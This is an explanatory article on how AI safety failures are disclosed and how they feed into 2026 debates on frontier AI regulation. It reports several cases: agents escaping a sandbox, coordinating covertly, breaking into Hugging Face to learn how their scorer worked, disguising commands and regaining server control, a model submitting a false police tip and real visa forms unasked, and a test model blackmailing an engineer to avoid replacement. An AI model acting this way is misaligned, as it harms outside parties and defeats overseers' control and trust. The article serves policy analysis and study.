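# Public disclosure of AI safety failures and its role in debates on frontier model regulation

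## Safety failures, disclosure and the regulation debate

Disclosing an AI safety failure means telling people outside the company that built an AI model about the model's dangerous or unauthorised behaviour. The company may publish an account voluntarily or file one because a law requires it. Journalists, outside testers and former employees may also disclose failures. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta usually learn of a failure first, and without disclosure nobody else may find out. Disclosure became more important in the debate over AI regulation in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and other developers reported failures of their own.

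### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the leading models in OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, several US laws use training computation as a proxy, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Many of the recent failures involve agents, which are models equipped with software that lets them take actions such as browsing websites, running code or filling in forms. Agents can take many steps without a person approving each one.

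A safety failure is dangerous or unauthorised behaviour by a model, or a breakdown of the safeguards around it, in testing or in use, whether or not anyone is hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites 2025 work in which Lynch and colleagues showed that models were capable of blackmail and deception. That behaviour was a safety failure even though the victims were fictional.

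An incident is a safety failure that had effects outside the test or task in which it arose, or crossed a limit the operator had set. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, generated example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that takes tips on unsolved killings. The model used the site's form to submit a false tip about a homicide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

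A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one. For example, engineers might find that the firewall around a test environment was open for a week, then learn from the logs that no agent went through it, though one easily could have.

Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their own working definition covers any event that caused real-world harm or could have done so, which makes a near-miss one type of incident. In guidance from October 2026, US federal agencies treat incidents and near-misses as separate categories and consider whether an agent broke through its operator's controls. The Philadelphia tip went to spam and never reached the police unit that vets tips, so it looks like a near-miss under Wei and Heim's definition, but it would probably be a full incident under the federal one.

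Totals of AI safety failures are hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga estimates that four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. His own tally, which adds other documented cases, is over 80. His firm has an interest in the problem, and neither figure is an official count.

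### Misuse, compromise and uninstructed action

A headline about an AI "hack" can refer to any of three quite different events.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to help cause harm. Wei and Heim's examples include a financial scam that took $25.6 million and the planning of attacks with explosives. The user may need a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to bypass the model's safeguards.

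In a compromise, an outsider attacks the AI system itself. The attacker might steal the model or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret signal. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case of uninstructed action, in which a model takes a harmful step that nobody asked for. Anthropic, which disclosed the case in October, had asked a model it was testing to fill in a mock version of a US government form. When the mock version did not load, the model went to the State Department's website and submitted the real form instead. The department received 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. It processed none of them and said its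 systems had not been compromised.

The distinction matters for regulation because the remedies have little in common. A developer can counter misuse by restricting access and training the model to refuse. Preventing compromise takes both ordinary and new kinds of security work. Uninstructed action raises the question of whether the developer can contain and monitor its own product, and a law aimed at criminals or hackers would not cover it. The case for publicity also differs. Wei and Heim point out that details of a security weakness can help the next attacker, whereas other developers need to hear about safety hazards to learn from them.

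Federal agencies have begun to sort failures in a similar but not identical way. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates cyberattacks on AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, which it puts in one group. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering separate parts of its incident-response guidance for the two categories, because a system that is secure against intruders can still do damage.

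The October 16, 2026 guidance goes further and gives uninstructed action a name. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It is voluntary guidance for companies that train and test highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". "SI agent" therefore means any AI agent, whether or not it outperforms people.

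NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may limit the task or preserve human oversight, and they may be explicit or implicit. An incident can happen in development, testing or use, and it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the operator.

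A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or the information on it. The Hugging Face breach was both, because OpenAI's agents caused it and Hugging Face's systems were the target. The visa applications fit only the control definition, as would an agent making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission. If a gang steals customer records from a hospital server without using AI, that is only a cybersecurity incident.

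The key word is "uninstructed", which the agencies use for actions that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed. An agent that follows an injected prompt therefore counts as instructed. The Mitiga executive calls this a blind spot, since the affected company suffers the same damage either way. He has a point about the victims, but the exclusion leaves a smaller gap than it seems to, because a hijacked agent that breaks into a system would normally still count as a cybersecurity incident, and the cause is different.

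The lower boundary is vaguer because the agencies do not say how large an action must be to count as "significant", and they leave severity scores to future work. Four days later, the NSA (2026) described the concept slightly differently in a press release, referring to significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that switched off its own monitor inside a sealed test would meet the joint definition but might not fall under the NSA's shorter wording.

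### Who is told

A developer that finds a failure can tell an authority in confidence, tell the affected party, or tell the public. These disclosures can happen at different times, as Anthropic's did in October 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered on September 28 that its model had sent the false homicide tip 72 days earlier, and it alerted the Philadelphia police on October 7. It published a report on October 9. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development and safety, said that Anthropic had contacted it with the details that same day.

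Anthropic's published report left out the names of the outside organisations, at the request of some of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The Philadelphia police identified themselves in a press release. The New York Times reported the visa applications, and a State Department spokesman confirmed the number.

The affected party, an authority and the public can each do something with a disclosure that the others cannot. The affected party can search its records and repair its systems, but only if it knows what to look for. The Philadelphia police had held the tip since July and found it after Anthropic told them. The affected party may also prefer to stay silent, so informing it does not ensure that anyone else finds out. An authority that receives reports from several companies can compare them and notice a pattern,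 and it can keep a dangerous technical detail secret while engineers fix the problem. But voters cannot judge a confidential report, and most legislators will never see it. Publication reaches legislators, rival developers and independent researchers at once, but the published version usually has too little detail for a victim to act on.

The October guidance has separate practices for informing affected parties, government and the public, and a duty to inform one does not imply a duty to inform the others. On the day of Anthropic's report, the Trump administration said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents. A company could meet both requirements without publishing anything.

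### What is in dispute

People disagree about whether frontier developers should have to publish safety plans that say how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. They also disagree about whether developers should have to report incidents, and to whom, whether outside auditors must check developers' accounts, and whether a government should have the power to stop a release or halt development altogether. Another dispute is whether states or the federal government should set the rules. California already requires frontier developers to report certain safety and security incidents to the state. A federal law could override such rules, which is called preemption. Supporters of preemption want one national standard instead of rules that differ by state. Opponents fear that Congress would remove the state duties and put something weaker, or nothing, in their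 place.

Positions on regulation do not divide neatly by party or industry. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the main figures' positions in mid-September 2026. Members of Congress from both parties backed binding rules, including audits, shutdown mechanisms and a federal power to suspend development if catastrophe is imminent. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further, seeking a permanent ban on "superintelligence". President Trump rejected the alarm as a "hoax" and argued that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, which is an objection to speed but not necessarily to regulation itself.

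On September 12, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development. The heads of three other companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI, agreed with him. Their agreement on pace does not commit any of them to a particular bill. Government can also take a voluntary approach, as in the October guidance, by describing good practice and leaving developers to adopt it.

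### From failure to law and back

A safety failure must be detected, disclosed and interpreted before the public and legislators can respond to it, and their response affects what developers disclose next. This process can stop at any stage. Even a serious failure never enters the debate if nobody detects it, and a detected failure may be known only to the developer's staff.

People begin interpreting a report as soon as it is published, and Anthropic and the Philadelphia police drew different conclusions from the same facts. Anthropic wrote that its cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police agreed that their own safeguards had limited the effect, but said this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide.

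A disclosure can prompt an official response, but timing alone does not show that it did. Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic's breaches had prompted the new notification requirement, according to Khaleej Times. The federal guidance appeared only a week later, but ExecutiveGov traces it to a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan and to a NIST workshop in May 2026, months before Anthropic found the tip.

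Other developers see the response to a disclosure before they decide whether to disclose their own failures. Wei and Heim warn that a voluntary reporting system will not work if companies expect to be fined for reporting. Criticism can also discourage reporting. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", which gives developers a reason to look harder and report sooner. But the police had not noticed the tip themselves, and Anthropic was criticized only because it came forward.

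## Why regulators and voters need information that developers hold

Arguments for disclosure usually start from the fact that developers see failures first. To prevent those failures by law, legislators have to decide which companies and models to cover, when a duty begins and what the company must then do. These decisions depend on what went wrong, how often and why, and legislators who do not know this will probably regulate the wrong thing. Voters need the information to judge the rules, and the people who wrote them, because they have not seen the problem themselves.

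### What only the developer can see

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, with the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity switched off. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online and then broke into Hugging Face, which announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI publicly disclosed five days later that the agents were its own. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, stress that one of the two models involved was unreleased, so the public could not have found the problem by using it.

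Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A university cannot build its own copy to study, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Tests before release have also become a less reliable guide to how models behave in real use, since models can now more often tell when they are being tested. The developer's own logs are often the best record of that behaviour.

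But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety. Once a model is in wide use, many of its harms occur where the developer cannot observe them. A bank, for example, may learn of a scam long before the company whose model was used to write the emails. The claim that developers see failures first is therefore strongest for actions a model takes without instruction during training and testing, and weaker for misuse after release.

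### Which decisions depend on which facts

A rule on frontier AI has to specify which developers and models it covers, how serious an event must be before a duty applies, and what the developer must then do. The facts needed to make these choices are often in developers' own records, which legislators cannot consult.

| What the developer may know | What it helps a regulator decide |
|---|---|
| How often the failure occurs | Whether the problem justifies a rule, and how many staff it would take to enforce |
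| How much harm it did or nearly did | Which events developers must report, and how heavy the penalties should be |
| How long detection and containment took | Whether to require closer monitoring, and what deadlines to set |
| Which safeguard failed | Whether to demand better isolation, tighter access or different training |
| Whether the model was released | Whether duties should begin at release or during development |
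| What instructions the model had | Whether the same thing is likely to happen in ordinary use |

Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. A law requiring developers to report a failure within two weeks of discovering it would not have shortened that delay, but a duty to review agents' logs every week might have. A legislator who knew only that a model had sent a false tip would have no basis for choosing between the two rules.

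Arnold and Llerena list similar gaps in what the public knew about the Hugging Face breach in July, when OpenAI had published only a summary. They wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar. If the sandbox was easy to escape, a minimum standard for isolation might be enough. If it was well built and the agents escaped anyway, a regulator might have to restrict the tests. Earlier warnings that nobody acted on would suggest a problem with management more than with engineering.

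Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a lack of information has often left regulators unprepared. Their example is the European Union's AI Act, whose early drafts did not cover foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The example is not ideal, because developers had already published papers about such models and the drafters may have been focused on other issues.

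The threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the computation used to train a model. As Bommasani and colleagues explain, legislators could instead set thresholds by a model's performance on tests for dangerous abilities, or by its number of users. But a developer learns the test results only after training the model, and the number of users only after releasing it. It can estimate the computation before training and prepare to comply. However, computation is a proxy for danger, and legislators cannot tell how good a proxy it is without data on which models fail and how badly.

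The missing facts can even bear on whether to legislate at all. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, point out that the US agencies for medicines, consumer protection and road safety already have recall and enforcement powers that apply to AI products. These powers may be enough for many AI risks, but the agencies need better information about where the risks arise. (Several of the same Stanford researchers worked on the California Report, so the two works are not independent support for reporting.)

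Regulators need less information for some kinds of rules. A law that made developers pay for any damage their models cause could leave the choice of safeguards to the developers, who know most about them. But victims would still have to find out whose model harmed them, and nobody could sue over a near miss in testing, because it harmed no one.

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, want reporting to make people aware of new risks, push developers towards better safety practices, and give policymakers enough information to respond. Under their proposal, details of training runs would go only to government because they are commercially sensitive. Information about test results, incidents, near-misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive its competitors' safety information only if it contributed its own, which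 would give companies a reason to take part.

### What voters need it for

Kolt and colleagues do not include the general public among their proposed recipients. But voters choose the people who write the rules, and unless they know something about a danger, they cannot tell whether a legislator has exaggerated it, ignored it or accepted a lobbyist's version of it. Confidential reports to a competent agency might be enough if better rules were the only aim, but Arnold and Llerena describe governments' lack of visibility into internal models as a problem "as much about democratic governance as it is about safety".

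In 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly raised concerns about the biosecurity risks of advanced AI, but the evidence came from internal studies that the company had not published. Gailmard and colleagues, who give this example, also note that AI companies sometimes have a reason to lobby for regulation, since it can protect them from potential competitors. Voters could trust Amodei or suspect his motives, but they could not check the evidence themselves.

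Some opponents of mandatory disclosure worry that it will lead to heavier regulation later. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that it might, but only because the information persuaded policymakers to act. The paper adds that it is hard to defend keeping a democratic society from learning about the products it uses.

Few voters will read incident reports, so the democratic argument for disclosure relies on journalists, rival politicians and independent researchers reading them and disagreeing about them in public. Bommasani and colleagues think policy should often favour publication because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to identify harms from technology.

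News coverage alone gives a distorted picture of AI failures. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) summarises research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which found that media attention to AI incidents varies substantially by theme and over time. A voter who relied on headlines might learn which failures make good stories, but would also need published incident counts to learn which are common.

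### Industries that withheld evidence

The California Report compares AI with industries that knew more about their risks than they told the public. In the 1950s outside researchers found strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but funded public statements that emphasised uncertainty, and one executive stated that "doubt is our product".

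The first US regulation of the tobacco industry came in 1966, two years after the Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. It required a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this over stronger warnings, and had opposed a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. The weaker federal regulation then preempted tougher state efforts, and opponents of preemption fear the same will happen with AI. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

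Climate research has a similar history. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possible flooding from melting ice. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming quite accurately, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have acknowledged the need for transparency and published safety frameworks. AI companies do, however, have more control over what outsiders can study. Epidemiologists could study smokers without the tobacco companies' permission, and climate scientists could measure the atmosphere, but outsiders can study an unreleased model only if the company allows it.

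The history of tobacco also complicates the case for disclosure. The public knew by 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but lawmakers did very little about it. Secrecy about internal research mattered, but so did lobbying and the companies' success in making a well-supported finding look controversial. Bommasani and colleagues accept this and conclude that independent parties must verify what companies publish. They recommend outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and a government system for collecting reports of harm.

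### Why companies may stay silent

In February 2023 users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes turned hostile and even threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems. Casper and colleagues complain that it never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind this behaviour, although such a report would have helped other researchers. They think Microsoft did not publish one simply because it would not have served the company's public relations.

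One result in economics suggests that companies would disclose their records without being forced to. The economist Paul Milgrom set out the argument in 1981, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers had zero, one, two, three and four serious failures last year, and that customers know this but not which developer is which. The developer with no failures publishes its record. Customers now expect the silent four to have had 2.5 failures on average, so the developer with one failure does better by publishing too. The expected average for the remaining developers rises to 3, and the developer with two failures publishes. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with four failures is silent, and customers can infer its record.

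The unravelling argument depends on conditions that AI developers do not meet. Disclosing has to cost nothing, which is rarely true of a safety failure. Readers have to be able to verify what a company publishes and know that every company has the information. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye showed that unravelling can stop if a company might be uninformed, because a company with bad news can then pass for one with no news.

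If a developer says nothing after a year of testing, its agents may have behaved well, they may have misbehaved without anyone noticing, or someone may have noticed and kept quiet. Even a developer with a good record cannot easily remove this doubt by publishing its logs, because it is much harder to prove that no failure happened than to prove that one did.

Outsiders can learn little from a developer's silence, as another invented example shows. Of 100 developers, 30 had a serious failure. Developers detect 80% of such failures and disclose half of those they detect, so 24 of the 30 know about their failure and 12 disclose it. The other 18 of the 30 are silent, as are the 70 developers that had no failure. Silence therefore lowers the chance that a developer had a failure only from 30% to 18 in 88, or about 20%.

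If developers disclosed 95% of the failures they detected, about seven of the 30 would remain silent, and the chance that a silent developer had had a failure would fall to about 9%. This helps developers that have nothing to report, because outsiders have more reason to take their silence as evidence that no failure occurred. Even if developers disclosed everything they detected, the chance would be about 8%, because six of the failures would go undetected. In general, if *p* is the initial chance of a failure, *d* the chance of detecting it and *s* the chance of disclosing it once detected, the chance after silence is *p*(1 − *ds*) / (1 − *pds*).

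Developers partly choose their own detection rate. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against describing dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer can use the documents in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

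Suppose a reporting law raised disclosure to 95% but made developers look less hard for failures, so that detection fell from 80% to 40%. When a developer reported no failure, there would be a 21% chance that one existed anyway, slightly higher than before the law. A law that requires developers to report failures therefore probably also has to require them to look for failures. Relatedly, Gailmard and colleagues argue that a reporting system will produce superficial compliance unless it fits the incentives of those who report.

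### Whether to wait for better evidence

Legislators who must decide whether to regulate AI now or wait for more facts face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting may leave society exposed.

Several prominent people have put more weight on the first danger. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 others argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

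Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard can be impossible to meet while companies control the evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful can be a good reason to postpone banning it, but is also a reason to require the label. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures that governments could adopt without settling which AI risks are real, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments and incident reporting.

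The two sides hold similar views on reporting. The 2024 article also called for incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no particular role. The California Report, on which Bommasani was a lead writer, went further and recommended mandatory reporting by developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers worldwide agree, likewise describes better reporting by frontier developers as a way for policymakers to help research.

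Casper and colleagues are less convincing on cost. The only downside they see to a registration rule is some unnecessary paperwork, which they consider practically negligible beside the risks of AI. But regulators would also have to read what companies submit. The California Report cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the responsible US agency billions of dollars over ten years. Handling reports on frontier AI should cost much less, because far fewer companies are involved. Even so, the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in fiscal 2024, as Gailmard and colleagues note, while Anthropic had a $4 billion investment from Amazon.

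Bommasani and colleagues and Gailmard and colleagues would both begin with a narrow set of reportable events to keep the volume of reports manageable. But to define that set, legislators need some idea of which failures matter, and they are supposed to learn that from the reports. Arnold and Llerena criticize the existing state laws for this problem. All three groups want agencies or legislators to be able to revise the criteria as they learn more.

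Even effective reporting does not remove the evidence dilemma. Legislators learn from it about failures that have already happened or nearly happened, but a catastrophe may have no close precedent. Casper and colleagues give the example of the Challenger space shuttle, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Its good record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings. Legislators who worry about such a disaster will still have to decide how far to act on forecasts.

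### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

A company can publish its failures and carry on as before. In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined a range of disclosure laws. They concluded that publication changes companies' conduct only if people can use the information in decisions they already make, and companies then notice the change in behaviour and respond. Los Angeles restaurants, for instance, display their hygiene grades in the window, where diners see them as they decide where to eat.

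The best-known test of mandatory disclosure is the Toxics Release Inventory, created by a 1986 US law. The law requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release but sets no limit on the amounts. The government publishes the figures for every site. Reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade. The economist James Hamilton found that companies' share prices dropped when the first figures came out in 1989, which suggests that investors had learned something new.

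It is hard to say how much of the fall publication caused, because other pollution rules tightened over the same period and factories estimated their own releases. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later found that large reported reductions did not always show up in government air monitor readings. This finding supports the California Report's case for outside verification.

Laws that make companies tell people when hackers have stolen their data seem to have had a smaller effect. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated the effect by using differences in when US states adopted these laws. In 2011 they reported that the laws had reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. California has amended its law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

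These results do not transfer directly to AI. A factory reports quantities every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so readers can compare one site or year with another. AI incidents have no common unit, and a year without reports could mean either that nothing failed or that no one was monitoring. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the effects of transparency are often diffuse and hard to measure. Some scholars warn of "transparency washing", in which companies publish information but nothing of substance changes.

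The people a failure affects may also be unable to respond to it. A diner who sees a poor hygiene grade can eat somewhere else, but the Philadelphia police never chose to use Anthropic's model, so they cannot punish Anthropic by switching to a competitor's. In such cases, disclosure will change the developer's conduct mainly through those with leverage over it, such as regulators, insurers and large business customers.

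## What developers disclose voluntarily

Developers disclose their models' failures mainly in system cards, which they release with a new model to describe how it behaved in tests, and in incident reports, which they publish after something has gone wrong. The developer writes both, holds most of the evidence and decides how much of it to show, although outsiders sometimes contribute to a system card or investigate part of an incident.

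### System cards

A typical system card covers the model's general abilities, how often it complies with harmful requests, whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and which safeguards the developer has added. Many cards also cover harmful things the model did without being told to. In the card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic described a fictional test in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other options, so the figure does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

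In the same card, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had examined an early version of the model and advised against releasing it. Anthropic said that later training had reduced the problem. Testers like Apollo are the main outside check on a system card, but they test the model and do not audit the document. They also depend on the developer for access, and the developer normally decides which versions they see and for how long.

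Some omissions are sensible. If a system card explained exactly how a model got around its safeguards, it would help people who wanted to do the same. Developers also withhold details of training and test design as trade secrets. But readers cannot easily tell whether a missing result was dangerous, commercially valuable or just embarrassing.

Developers have sometimes published system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card some weeks later, and xAI did much the same with Grok 4 that summer. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. California now requires large developers to publish some safety information with each new frontier model, so system cards are no longer entirely voluntary.

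A bigger gap concerns unreleased models. An internal research prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, and it would probably never have had a system card because OpenAI never intended to release it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* mentions another case from the same month. OpenAI had paused a not-yet-released model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI announced this the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. A legislator relying on system cards would not have learned of either case at the time.

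### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known comparison, scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models, from training data to use after release. It is produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. IBM, which does not build frontier models, scored highest with 95. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, though part of the drop may reflect changes in the questions and the companies covered.

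These scores measure how much a company publishes about its models in general, which is only loosely related to whether it discloses its failures. A company can gain points by describing the sources of its training data and would not necessarily lose any for not disclosing that an agent escaped from a test.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on overall safety in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025, its reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies grades in the D range. KQED reports that in a later edition covering nine companies, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. The institute wants much stricter regulation, and its grades partly reflect its own view of how a careful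 company would behave.

Neither index counts incidents. KQED reported that, as of late July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a containment failure. Meta has since disclosed that its models also got into outside organisations' systems, according to Mission Local. Nobody could have used Meta's low transparency score in 2025 to predict whether this would happen.

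### The Hugging Face breach in July

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach, on July 16, three days after the intrusion ended. It said that an attacker had used a malicious dataset to get into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions. It wrote that this matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been predicting. Hugging Face had stopped the attack itself, but it did not say whose agents were responsible.

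OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, asking on July 17 whether the breach had exposed any of OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but nobody connected this with Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on July 20 they contacted Hugging Face again so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

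Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the affair. It also shows how easily OpenAI could have taken longer to find out. The July 19 alert was set off by a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the breach of Hugging Face.

OpenAI published its first statement on July 21. The disclosure was voluntary in the sense that no law clearly required it, but Hugging Face had already made the breach public and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a developer does when nobody else knows about a failure.

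In that statement OpenAI (2026) mentioned two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and called its findings preliminary. It did not answer most of the questions that Arnold and Llerena listed, including whether there had been earlier warnings. Outsiders also could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The number of models was unclear too, since Bloomberg had reported three.

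A week later, OpenAI added to the statement, describing the "pre-release" model as a research prototype that it had never planned to release and disclosing that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes do not mean public reporting has failed, and that the real failure would be changing the claims silently. That seems right, and OpenAI did date its updates. But early versions of a story reach the most people, and some readers will have formed their view of the incident from a statement that OpenAI later had to clarify.

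One of the updates was accurate but narrow. OpenAI wrote on July 28 that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that a model from the same family as Astra, its next major release, had used keys left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator control of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI stressed that this was a distinct model with different final training. Someone who had read only the July statement would probably still have been surprised by the August disclosure.

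### What the August reports added

OpenAI gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on August 5 and published a 37-page technical report on August 26. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control them, published a 91-page investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the source of the best-known figures in the case. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

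The most damaging answer was that staff had seen earlier warnings. Agents had begun leaving one another messages on a shared server in mid-May, and by May 26 some had used that server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both around the same time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the type of test that later led to the breach, and decided that they did not need to stop it.

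In early July the agents overloaded the server, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made several fixes and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that with hindsight some signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

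The investigators also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. In July, OpenAI had said that the agents wanted the answers to ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test they were taking. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of that month that the agents might not have considered this cheating. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. But they wrongly expected an automated scorer to check how they had got the answers, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. Agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

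In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent disguised the command it was running, always on a small scale. The agents seem to have been hiding these commands from the scorer, not from OpenAI's staff. This could matter legally, because one of the tests for reporting under state law is whether a model deceived its developer. Arnold and Llerena had been unable to settle that question from what was public in July.

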